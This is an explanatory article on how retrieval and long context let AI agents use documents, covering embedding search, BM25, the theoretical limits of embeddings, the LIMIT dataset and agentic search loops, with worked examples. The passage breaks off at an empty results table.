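# Retrieval and long context in AI agents: how access to documents changes what an agent can do

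## What a model knows from training and what it reads while working

Retrieval and long context both let a language model work with text that was not in its training data. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. With a long context, the input grows as the model works to include whole documents and the results of its own earlier steps. Both matter most in specialised fields, where the text needed to answer a question is often new, private or obscure. They also matter for safety, since some specialised documents describe attacks on computer systems or work with dangerous organisms.

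A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given a series of tokens, it calculates which token is likely to follow, adds one, and repeats. The calculation uses the model's weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. After training, the weights stay fixed. The training text ends at a date called the training cutoff, and nothing published later has affected the weights. Neither has anything that was never public. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives yesterday's news, a client's files and a product catalogue as examples of material the weights lack. Further training could add such material, but it requires access to the weights, costs more as the data grows, and can damage what the model could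 already do.

Any information missing from the model's weights has to come from its context, which is all the text available to it at a given step, including instructions, documents and its own earlier output. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. Early windows held a few thousand tokens, about the length of a long article, while those of 2026 hold whole manuals.

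### Closed-book and open-book answers

Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights with no document in the context. Testers can find out how much of an answer comes from the weights by asking the same question without the relevant document (a closed-book test) and with it (an open-book test).

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, compared scores of both kinds in the paper that gave retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, its name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For every question, a retriever picked out a handful of passages by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts), and a second model, the generator, wrote an answer from the question and the passages. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted average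 over the retrieved passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Each passage contributes to an answer's score the weight the retriever gives the passage, multiplied by the probability the generator assigns to the answer with that passage in its context. An answer scores highly when passages that match the query well make it probable.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, this system gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time. The best closed-book model in the comparison scored 36.6%, although it had 11 billion weights and the RAG generator had only 400 million. On WebQuestions, another set, the best RAG version led by less than a point (45.5% against 44.7%), so the benefit of looking things up depended heavily on the questions. The comparison is a little unfair in both directions, because the systems differed in more than their access to Wikipedia.

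A second experiment in the same paper is cleaner, because the system's weights stayed the same and only the text it read changed. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from either date. With the copy that matched the year in question, the system named the right person in 70% of cases for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong copy, it was right in 12% and 4% of cases.

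A model answering with retrieved documents still uses knowledge stored in its weights. On Natural Questions, the system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. When it wrote a quiz question about Hemingway, the generator used the passages to start each book title but could complete the title from memory. An open-book score therefore reflects both reading and recall, and it means little without a closed-book score for comparison. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests parametric knowledge, search, and grounding in a supplied document separately.

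Another way to stop a model from answering from memory is to use documents that no model can have learned. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts invent a legal system for a fictional country, alter real technical specifications, and collect very new or niche material such as manuals for recent products. A model given the resulting tasks without the documents solved fewer than 1% of them.

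### Learning without a change of weights

Text in the context can change what a model does as well as which facts it can state. If a prompt includes a few worked examples of an invented notation, a capable model will often handle the next one correctly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that this process, called in-context learning, doesn't change the model's parameters.

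That sounds odd only if one thinks of the weights as the whole of the model's behaviour. The output depends on the weights and on the context together, so a different context is enough to produce a different output. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make the point exact for the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. In each block of a transformer, an attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into a vector for the current token, and a further layer multiplies that vector by a matrix of weights W. Let a be the vector that arrives when the context is absent and a′ the vector that arrives when it is present. With the context, the layer computes Wa′. It would have reached the same result without the context if its weights had been

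W + W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The added term is a matrix of rank one, which is about the smallest change a matrix can have. So reading a document has the same effect on that step as a small edit to the weights would. But the weights don't actually change, and the equivalent edit differs from token to token because the vectors do. The algebra also doesn't explain why the edit tends to be useful. Dherin and colleagues call the mechanisms of in-context learning largely unknown.

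The model stores nothing from the manual, so it loses what it learned when the context is cleared. A chatbot appears to remember the conversation because its software sends the earlier turns along with each new message. Making the learning last takes another round of training, which ordinary use does not include. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes one method, in which a model with retrieved evidence in its context acts as the teacher for an add-on memory. The memory learns to shift the model's predictions towards those it makes with the evidence, so later questions need no search.

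### An agent with an unfamiliar instrument

A language model can only produce text (Weber, 2026, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*). To act, it writes a tool call, a request for outside software to run a search, execute code or operate a device. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. An agent is a model running in this loop, choosing actions and receiving their results until it judges the task complete.

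Suppose a laboratory buys a plate reader, an instrument that measures how much light passes through small samples. A model has to measure sixteen samples with it, but the manual came out three months after the model's training cutoff. The harness gives the model one tool that sends a command to the instrument and returns its reply, and another that searches a folder of manuals.

If the folder is empty, the model relies on what it learned in training about older readers and writes a plausible but wrong command in their style. The reader returns "unknown command", the harness adds that message to the context, and the model tries a variant. It might eventually guess the right name, but more likely it will run out of guesses and report failure.

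If the manual is now in the folder and the agent retrieves only the half page on the measuring command, it gets the command's name and arguments right immediately. The reader still returns an error because its lamp needs ten minutes to warm up, which the manual explains in another chapter.

When the whole manual is in the context, at perhaps 80,000 tokens, the agent also has the warm-up rule and the instruction to calibrate on an empty plate before the first measurement. It can work out the full sequence before it sends anything. But the manual cannot include the current condition of this particular reader, whose door somebody has left open.

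The agent finds that out from the replies. After several error messages, its context includes the lamp's current temperature, the commands that failed, and the fact that the door is open. It asks a person to close the door, waits, and measures the samples. It can now run this machine better than it could have with the manual alone. If the next user starts a session with an empty context and no manual, the agent will have to guess the command's name again, unless the harness has saved notes.

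In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) built Coscientist, an agent based on GPT-4, and had it run chemical reactions on a liquid-handling robot. The equipment included a heating and shaking module released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist's first program used the wrong method name for the module. It then searched the robot's documentation and rewrote the program, which ran, and chemical analysis found the intended products. This was a demonstration without a matched run that lacked the documentation, so it does not measure how much the documentation helped. In another test, Coscientist read the documentation for a remote laboratory's own programming language, which GPT-4 did not know, and wrote valid code for an analysis. The laboratory ran the code, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample, so valid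 code did not guarantee a problem-free analysis.

Connections between agents and instruments are still custom-built, often one by one, according to *LAP* (2026), which proposes a common protocol for them. A person can also do part of the harness's job by hand. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers put information from manufacturers' documentation into ChatGPT prompts and refined the resulting code with feedback from the system.

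Coscientist also differs from the 2020 form of RAG in what determines whether a search happens. Lewis and colleagues' system searched for every question, whether or not the generator needed the documents. Weber notes that in this narrow sense of RAG, the language model plays no part in retrieval and only writes an answer from what it receives. In the agentic form common by 2026, the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often, as Tang and colleagues explain.

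### Facts, procedures and current state

To use the plate reader, the agent needed facts, such as the name of a command, and the procedure of warming up, calibrating and measuring in that order. It also needed to know the current state of the system, including that the door was open. An agent depends on fresh readings or on someone telling it for that kind of information.

A real harness keeps much the same division. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to a microscope that images surfaces atom by atom with a very sharp tip. The agents had to restore damaged tips, which can take an expert hours. Their harness stored facts in a "memory" (for example, that a certain sequence of motor steps is safe on one sample and dangerous on another) and procedures in "skills".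 Both grew as a human expert taught the agent. To track state, the harness took measurements after each action and added them to the context.

The agents struggled most when they didn't know the machine's current condition. When the motor that moves the tip jammed and nobody told the agent, it guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the surrounding glue, and ordered longer moves. In a later run, the opening prompt mentioned the jam, and Claude Opus 5 moved in short steps, checked each one, and produced a usable tip in under two hours. One sentence about the machine's condition probably helped more here than another chapter on microscope theory would have. Some information about the machine's condition never reaches the context. The agents couldn't directly see the atoms at the end of the tip, and when researchers secretly bent one tip, the agent worked on it for a long time without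 ever working out what was wrong.

Giving a model documents does not by itself give it the skill to apply them. Cheng and colleagues gave a weaker model, GPT-5.4 mini, a byte-identical copy of the prompt that disclosed the jam. It started with short moves, went back to long ones, and never delivered a working tip. A single run proves little by itself, but a much larger body of results supports the same conclusion.

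The ten models that Dou and colleagues tested on CL-bench solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks when given the necessary text in context. The best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have followed. The scoring is strict: a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every item on a checklist of about seventeen. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the items while passing under 23% of the tasks. Most failures were near misses. In one example, a model must record anomalies in a stream of events, and the documentation prescribes an exact label for a missing event. A model that detects the missing event but omits the label fails, even though it found the relevant content.

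Zhong and colleagues then tried twelve methods for improving retrieval, reorganising the context or checking the answer. None beat giving GPT-5.1 the full text by more than one percentage point. The pass rate rose to 28% when the model wrote out the rules it found in the context before answering, then checked its draft against them and corrected it.

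## How embedding-based retrieval finds a passage

In the plate-reader example, a search found the half page on the measuring command but missed the rule about warming up the lamp. Many retrieval systems choose passages by comparing embeddings. Before any query arrives, the software splits the documents into passages, turns each passage into an embedding and stores the embeddings in an index. It then turns each query into an embedding and looks up the k passages whose embeddings are closest. A slower model often reorders those passages, and the best few go into the prompt. Any of these steps can lose the passage that mattered, and the model then usually answers without any sign that something is missing.

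### Splitting documents into passages

The simplest splitter cuts the text every few hundred tokens, with some overlap between neighbouring passages. It is fast and predictable, but Tang and colleagues point out that it cuts thoughts in the middle, so an embedding may represent a fragment that makes little sense alone. Suppose the manual has the sentence "Let the lamp warm up before using any command in this chapter", followed by six pages of commands. If that sentence ends up in one passage and the measuring command in another, a search for the command finds it without the instruction to warm up the lamp.

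Some splitters look for better places to cut. LumberChunker has a language model work through the text and mark where the subject changes. Meta-Chunking avoids most of that computation by cutting where a model's uncertainty about the text crosses a threshold. Late chunking runs the whole document through the encoder (the model that produces embeddings) before splitting it, then averages the token vectors within each passage. The embedding of the measuring command then reflects some of the chapter around it. That can make the passage easier to find, but the agent still receives only the passage's own text, which doesn't include the warm-up rule.

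Passages also tend to state facts, while queries ask for them, so a query may look less like the passage that answers it than it should. The Doc2query method generates questions that a document could answer and indexes them with the document. The system splits documents into passages and adds these questions before the first query, when nobody can check whether it chose the right splits and questions.

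### Turning text into a vector

The encoder is itself a transformer, usually a much smaller one than the model that writes the answer. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) describe a typical design in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*. Their encoder produces a vector for every token, and a further layer converts each vector to a chosen length, called the embedding dimension. The average of the converted vectors is the embedding. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 numbers, while web-scale search generally uses embeddings with fewer than a thousand.

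An average of several hundred token vectors preserves the general subject of a passage better than its details. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) calls this the single-vector bottleneck, in which a high score may reflect overall relatedness but not the one phrase that decides whether the passage is relevant. If the manual describes two versions of the plate reader in nearly identical wording, their passages will probably have nearly identical embeddings.

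To compare a query with a passage, the software multiplies their vectors number by number and adds up the results (the dot product). Most encoders scale their vectors to length one, in which case the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take the query (0.8, 0.6) and three passages:

- A = (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
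- B = (1, 0) scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80
- C = (0, 1) scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

With k = 2, the search returns A and B.

### Training the encoder

An untrained encoder would scatter texts with little regard to their meaning. Contrastive training fixes this with examples: a query q, a passage p⁺ that answers it, and some passages p⁻ that don't. The encoder's weights change so as to reduce the loss

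L = −log [ exp(q·p⁺/τ) / ( exp(q·p⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·p⁻/τ) ) ]

The fraction lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when the right passage scores far above the wrong ones. The temperature, τ, controls how much a difference in score counts. With τ = 1 and A as the right passage, the fraction in the example is only 0.39 and the loss 0.94, although A already ranks first. Killingback and colleagues used τ = 0.02 for one of their two families of encoders, which raises the fraction to 0.9997 and leaves training almost nothing to correct. If B were the right passage, with the same τ, the loss would be about 8, and training would move the query's vector towards B and away from A.

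The choice of wrong passages matters a good deal in training. An encoder can easily separate a question about lamps from a random passage about tax law, so trainers add "hard negatives", passages that look relevant but aren't. Some of these may actually be relevant passages that nobody labelled. Killingback and colleagues had this problem with part of their data and kept those passages out of the contrastive loss.

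The encoder also learns what counts as relevant from its training examples. If those examples were short web questions, it may do poorly when the query is a paragraph describing a half-remembered scientific paper.

### From the index to the prompt

Comparing a query with every passage is slow when there are many. With 10 million passages and 1,024 dimensions, it takes about 20 billion arithmetic operations per query. An approximate nearest-neighbour index avoids most of these operations. One common kind links each embedding to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the query. Another groups the embeddings into clusters and searches only the nearest ones. Killingback and colleagues use a rough estimate in which the number of operations grows with the logarithm of the number of passages, which would reduce the 20 billion to tens of thousands. However, the search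 may end in the wrong part of the index and miss the closest passage. Its results almost never match those of the full comparison completely, though they often come close.

The query's wording can also make the search return the wrong passages. A method called HyDE has a language model write a made-up answer and searches with it, because a document looks more like an answer than like a question. Tang and colleagues warn that the retriever will match the made-up text whether or not the collection supports it. An agent can also reword a query after reading poor results.

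A passage in place k + 1 never reaches the model, even if it scores almost as well as the one in place k. A plain top-k search also always returns k passages, even when nothing in the collection is useful. With short vectors, a larger collection creates more chances for an irrelevant passage to land near the query. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier evidence that these false matches build up faster for short dense vectors than for methods that match words. It also finds that ready-made retrievers tend to miss passages about particular people or things, and that these misses are regular enough to predict.

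A reranker can correct the order of the retrieved passages. The encoder had to compress each passage before the query was available, but a reranker takes the query and one passage together as input, so it can use the details that matter to that query. It is far too slow to run on millions of passages, so a system might retrieve a hundred, rerank them and keep five. The reranker cannot recover a passage that was not among the hundred.

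Finally, the system uses the retrieved passages to produce an answer. The original RAG system of Lewis and colleagues averaged the generator's probability for an answer over the retrieved passages, with weights that come from the same kind of fraction as the training loss. In the example, without a temperature, A, B and C get weights of 0.39, 0.33 and 0.27. If the generator gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with A, 0.2 with B and 0.1 with C, the average is about 0.45, so the two weaker passages halve the probability that A alone would give. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) sets out step by step a simpler design that joins all the passages to the query in one prompt. The model can then combine facts from several passages, but the retrieval scores no longer limit the influence of a bad passage, and the model has to select the relevant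 text itself.

### Matching words with BM25

Search engines found documents long before embeddings, mostly by matching words. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, is still the standard method. For a query x and a passage d, it adds up a score for each query word t that occurs in the passage:

score(x, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avgdl) ]

Here f(t, d) is how often the word t occurs in the passage d, |d| is the passage's length, and avgdl is the average passage length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is high for words that few passages contain. k₁ and b are adjustable constants.

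The fraction limits how much repeating a word can raise the score. With a usual setting of k₁ = 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence counts as 1, two count as 1.4, and ten count as just under 2. The last bracket corrects for length, so a long passage doesn't rank higher merely because it contains more words.

Rare words dominate the BM25 score. In one common version of IDF, a word that occurs in one passage out of 10,000 has a weight of about 8.8, and a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. This makes BM25 well suited to exact identifiers such as error codes, part numbers and function names. If the plate reader returns "E-4172", BM25 ranks the passage with that string at or near the top. An encoder splits the string into several tokens that mean little by themselves, and may well place E-4172 and E-4127 close together. But for a query about lamp warm-up, BM25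 gives a score of zero to a passage that says "let the bulb reach operating temperature". An encoder has a good chance of matching the two because training has brought paraphrases together. Neither method is always better, and Tang and colleagues cite a study of retrieval for language modelling in which a ready-made BM25 beat three popular embedding-based retrievers.

Many systems run both and merge the results. The scores are hard to add, because a BM25 score has no fixed upper limit and a cosine cannot exceed 1. Reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only the positions. Each passage gets

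1 / (60 + rank in the first list) + 1 / (60 + rank in the second list)

A passage that ranks 3rd in both lists scores 2/63 = 0.0317. One that ranks 1st and 10th scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307, so the passage that both methods rank fairly high wins. It wins because the constant 60 makes the difference between first and third place small. Without the constant, the second passage would win by 1.1 to 0.67.

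The same property can also make the ranking worse. A passage that BM25 ranks first but the embedding search misses scores 1/61 = 0.0164, slightly less than a passage ranked 60th in both lists. In a search for an error code, that order may be wrong, and a reranker then has to correct it.

### Sets of passages that no query can return

Some failures of embedding search come from having too few dimensions rather than from bad training. Adding a fourth passage, D = (−0.6, −0.8), to the three in the two-dimensional example gives six possible pairs. All the vectors lie on a circle, and a query returns the two at the smallest angle to it, which are always next to each other on the circle. A lies between B and C on one side of the circle and D on the other, so no query can return exactly B and C. The pair A and D is impossible for the same reason. In three dimensions, four vectors can point to the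 corners of a regular tetrahedron, and a query can then return any pair.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, generalised this. They considered n documents and required that for every set of k documents some query returns exactly that set. They also required a safety gap: each document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than each document outside it. This is possible only if the embedding dimension d satisfies

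d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of n.

The proof compares the queries for two different sets, S and T, where document i is only in S and document j is only in T. The query for S must score i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for T must score j above i by at least 2γ. It follows algebraically that the two queries are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of these balls. If there are more sets than that, at least one set has no query that meets the scoring requirement.

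With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly normal for real models, a million documents and k = 10 require at least 52 dimensions, which is no obstacle. The minimum rises to 425 for k = 100 and to 3,296 for k = 1,000, which is more than most working systems use. So the bound starts to matter when a query has hundreds of relevant documents and users may ask for any combination of them. Without the safety gap, the bound almost disappears. An appendix to the same paper notes that about 2k dimensions are then enough for any number of documents, but only if the computer stores the numbers with unlimited precision.

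### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 short documents lists fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes. Every query has the form "Who likes X?", and exactly two documents answer it. The answers to all 1,000 queries come from the same 46 documents, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

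The measure is recall at k, the share of the relevant documents that appear in the first k results. If a query has two relevant documents and one is in the top 100, recall at 100 is 50% for that query. The table gives average recall in per cent, with each embedding model at its full dimension. The last column is for a small version of the task with only the 46 documents.

| Retriever | Recall at 2, 50,000 documents | Recall at 100, 50,000 documents | Recall at 2, 46 documents |
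|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embeddings | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |

Embedding models with thousands of dimensions mostly failed at a task that a word search nearly solves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly in the small version of the task when given the queries and all 46 documents in a single prompt.

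The dataset favors BM25 because its queries and documents use the same word for the same thing. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the documents of the small version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%, leaving BM25 below most of the embedding models.

GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model. It keeps a vector for every token instead of averaging them, so its index grows with the number of tokens. To score a document, it finds the best-matching document token for each query token and adds up those best scores. Weller and colleagues left open whether multi-vector models escape the theoretical limit. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) points out that one vector as long as all the token vectors together might do just as well, which earlier comparisons had not ruled out. Garg and Shiragur (2026),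 in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, ruled this out for ranking documents. They constructed families of queries and documents for which a single vector must grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while a set of vectors needs to grow only polynomially.

### Whether the dimension is to blame

The length of the embeddings does not seem to explain why models fail on LIMIT. With γ = 0.1, the theorem's formula requires only three dimensions for all pairs of 46 documents. Weller and colleagues also optimised the vectors directly, without text or an encoder, and found a perfect arrangement in 12 dimensions. They note that the failure of models with thousands of dimensions suggests other weaknesses in the architecture.

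With k = 2 and 45 dimensions, their optimiser succeeded with up to about 626 documents. Extending the trend, they estimated limits of 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, replaced the contrastive loss given above, which Weller and colleagues had used, with a sigmoid loss, which judges each pair of query and document separately. About five dimensions were then enough for k = 2, almost regardless of the number of documents. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the gap between relevant and irrelevant documents can be small in such an arrangement, but it does make the extrapolation to millions of documents doubtful. Bangachev and colleagues also proved that the dimension needed for the widest possible gap, up to a constant factor, grows as k · log(n/k), so a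 collection a thousand times larger needs only a modest increase in dimension.

The encoders seem unable to put a new query in the right place. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested on 20 datasets, including LIMIT, whether retrieval fails because no good query vector exists or because the encoder doesn't produce it. They kept the encoder's document vectors and used the known correct documents to compute, for each query, a vector that ranks those documents as high as possible. These vectors reached a recall of 95% or more on nearly all the datasets, even with a small encoder from 2019. The encoders' own query vectors rarely exceeded 50% and often fell below 25%.

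Fine-tuning helped the encoder only on queries it had been trained on. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries share few words with their answers, a fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder had 98% recall on the training queries and 25% on new ones. On LIMIT, it learned the training queries perfectly but scored 7% on new ones, although its training had included all the relevant documents. A fine-tuned multi-vector model scored 99.8% on the same new queries. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend partly on their fine-tuning method and that better encoders may exist. Their 95% is also an upper bound that only someone who already had the answers could reach.

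The theorem is a valid bound on what any query vector can do, but on present evidence it explains little of LIMIT's low scores. The limits that Weller and colleagues state for their own work support this conclusion. The theorem applies only to single-vector models. It requires every set to be retrieved without errors, and there is no version yet for users who can accept a few. It also can't be used to predict which combinations a given model will miss.

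### What longer vectors buy

If dimension were the main constraint, longer vectors should keep improving retrieval. Killingback and colleagues tested this with 13 encoders of 4 million to 1 billion weights and embeddings of 32 to more than 28,000 dimensions. As a measure they used the training loss, calculated against 256 random passages per query. For a given encoder, the loss followed the curve

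L(D) = A / D^α + δ

where D is the dimension and A, α and δ are constants fitted to the data. The first term shrinks as the vectors get longer, and δ is what remains however long they are. For one encoder with 41 million weights, the fitted curve gives a loss of 0.148 at 32 dimensions, 0.027 at 256 and 0.024 at 1,024. After that, it is practically flat.

A larger encoder often helped more than a longer vector. On one test set, an encoder with 29 million weights and 8,192-dimensional vectors did worse than one with 41 million weights and 256-dimensional vectors. The longer vectors take up 32 times the storage, or about 330 gigabytes instead of 10 for 10 million passages at four bytes per number.

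These results are for queries similar to the training queries. On legal questions and searches for scientific papers, longer vectors still tended to help, but the results were erratic, and several encoders did worse with longer vectors. Random passages are also an easy test, since most are unrelated to the query. The curve probably understates how hard it is to separate two passages on nearly the same subject, which is the usual problem in a technical manual.

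### Good retrieval and good answers

Recall at k is an imperfect target because a system can improve it without giving better answers. It also depends on labels that may be incomplete. MS MARCO, a standard collection of web queries, marks only one or two relevant passages per query, so a retriever that finds an unmarked passage gets no credit, even if the passage answers the question perfectly. A score on one benchmark may also poorly predict the score on another. Of the six embedding models that Weller and colleagues compared, Qwen3 scored highest on the widely used BEIR benchmark and second lowest on LIMIT.

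Raising k can never lower recall, since the earlier results are still there. But it adds more distractors, which are passages that look relevant but don't help, and a model may copy a wrong command from one of them. Recall also doesn't measure what the model does with the text. The models tested on CL-bench had every necessary document in their context and still failed most of the tasks, while Lewis and colleagues' system answered some questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

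Recall also counts every relevant passage equally, whatever the task needs. If five passages give the same command name, finding one is enough, though recall is only 20%. For the plate reader, two different passages were relevant, and recall was 50% when the search found the measuring command and missed the warm-up rule. Recall would also have been 50% if the search had found the warm-up rule and missed the command, but the agent would then have waited ten minutes for the lamp and had to guess the command.

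## How an agent searches, reads and searches again

A fixed pipeline is designed to run one search per question, and the model answers from whatever comes back. If a search for the plate reader's measuring command misses the warm-up rule, the model answers without it. An agent can search again. If the instrument's error message mentions the lamp, the agent can look up "lamp" in the manual, find the rule, wait ten minutes and resend the command.

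### From a fixed pipeline to a loop

Fixed pipelines can be fairly elaborate. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues built one for *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) in which a router first compares the query with example queries to decide whether it needs a search. A language model then rewrites the query as a made-up answer (the HyDE method), a retriever fetches 20 passages, and a reranker reorders them. Each step runs once, in that order. In the agentic version, the model makes these choices itself and can repeat the search until it judges the results good enough to answer from.

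Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, write such a loop in two lines. At step t, the model's context is

C_t = [I, x, y₀, O₀, …, y_{t−1}, O_{t−1}]

where I stands for the instructions, x for the question, each y for something the model wrote and each O for the result that came back. The model then produces its next output from that context:

y_t ~ π(· | C_t)

The output y_t is either another tool call or the final answer. If the agent searches again, its later queries can use words from documents it has already read. The agent stops when the model writes an answer, whether or not it has found everything.

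Most custom-built agents follow a 2023 pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. The reasoning stays in the context and influences the next query. Other methods train the model to make search decisions. Self-RAG, also from 2023, teaches a model when to retrieve and how to criticise what it retrieved (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, *Beyond Top-K*, 2026). Search-R1, from 2025, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many searches and training makes the choices that earned a reward more likely.

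### Why a second search helps

Suppose a question needs three documents, and a search finds each one with probability 0.8. If the searches are independent, one pass finds all three with probability 0.8³ = 0.51. If the agent can retry once for each missing document, and the retries are also independent, the chance of missing a given document twice is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The agent then finds each document with probability 0.96 and all three with probability 0.96³ = 0.88.

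Real retries are not independent. The first search usually missed the document for a reason, such as a difference in vocabulary between the document and the question, and a second query from the same model on the same index may well fail for the same reason. Ferrazzi and colleagues measured part of this effect. Their agent searched again in only 10% of cases, and when it did, 53% of the documents were the same as before. If a retry finds a missing document 30% of the time instead of 80%, the agent has an 86% chance of finding each document, and its chance of finding all three falls from 88% to 64%. The calculation also assumes that the agent knows something is missing, but an agent with two of the three documents and a plausible answer may not search again.

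Some documents are nearly impossible to find until the agent has read another one. Suppose a user asks how long a lamp takes to warm up. The manual gives the lamp's model number, and a separate data sheet gives the warm-up time for that model. A single search based on the question is very unlikely to find the right data sheet, because the question doesn't include the model number. An agent that reads the manual first can search for that number.

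Tamang and colleagues first tried a simpler case of the same kind, asking for the difference between two figures in the 780-page accounts of an Indian state government. The figures are 47 lines apart, and the document doesn't state their difference. In a pilot run, a pipeline that returned eight passages never retrieved both figures. An agent that could search the text and read any stretch of lines found both and subtracted one from the other.

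### What the loop adds to a fixed pipeline

Ferrazzi and colleagues compared their fixed and agentic systems one decision at a time. They measured ranking with nDCG@10, which adds 1/log₂(1 + i) for each relevant document at position i in the top ten and divides the sum by the highest possible sum. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0 when it falls outside the top ten.

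The agent chose better search words on average, scoring 0.556 across four collections, compared with 0.528 for the fixed rewriting step and 0.503 for the user's own words. But the user's own words did best on two of the four, a set of finance questions and a grammar forum. The agent was also worse than the fixed pipeline at choosing among the results. On those same two collections, the pipeline scored 0.495 with its reranker, while the agent, which could only search again, scored 0.439, slightly below the 0.455 from a single plain search.

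The agent decided almost perfectly whether to search on finance and grammar questions, but on FEVER, where users submit factual claims for checking, it searched for only 49.3% of the claims that required it. The paper's text describes the opposite error, too many searches, but that doesn't fit the scores in its table. General factual claims are where a model is most likely to rate its existing knowledge as sufficient. The agentic system also used 3.3 times as many input tokens on average and took 1.5 times as long.

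This agent could search only an embedding index, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of repeated searching from the effect of the search tool. Tamang and colleagues tried to separate the two by testing several setups on 51 questions about the state accounts, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a single embedding search, the model answered 15.7% of the questions correctly, or 35.3% after tuning. An agent that could search the embedding index repeatedly scored 27.5%. An agent that could also search repeatedly, but with tools for matching text and reading chosen lines, scored 58.8%.

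Much of this gap comes from the document's structure. Nearly 87% of its lines are table rows, so thousands of similar numbers have similar embeddings. A figure's unit is typically in a header 13 lines above it, and the two units used, lakh and crore, differ by a factor of 100. An agent that sees where a figure is in the document can read up to the header.

But a single BM25 search, with no loop, scored 51.0% at about a third of the agent's cost. The agent's 58.8% amounts to four more correct answers, far too few to tell the two apart. Two simplified versions of the agent scored 66.7%, and their lead over the full version is just as inconclusive. The benchmark also covers only one document, and Tamang and colleagues wrote the questions. They acknowledge adding some in areas where they knew passage retrieval was weak. The result is decent evidence that embedding search works poorly for dense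 tables, but weak evidence that the loop helps.

### Grep and vector search inside agents

Coding agents often search with grep, a decades-old program that returns the lines matching a pattern. It needs no index and doesn't match text by meaning. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) compared it with vector search (retrieval by embeddings) in their own harness, Chronos, and in three command-line agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Five models answered 116 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. Each history had 39 to 66 sessions, most of them irrelevant to the question. The vector tool also reranked its results, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

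In the first experiment, the harness either put search results directly into the context or wrote them to a file that the model had to open or search. A second experiment varied the number of irrelevant sessions. Its largest setting used the full histories again, with results in the context, so it should have reproduced the scores in the first two columns of the table below. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

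| Harness and model | Grep, in context | Vector, in context | Grep, files | Vector, files | Grep, second experiment | Vector, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
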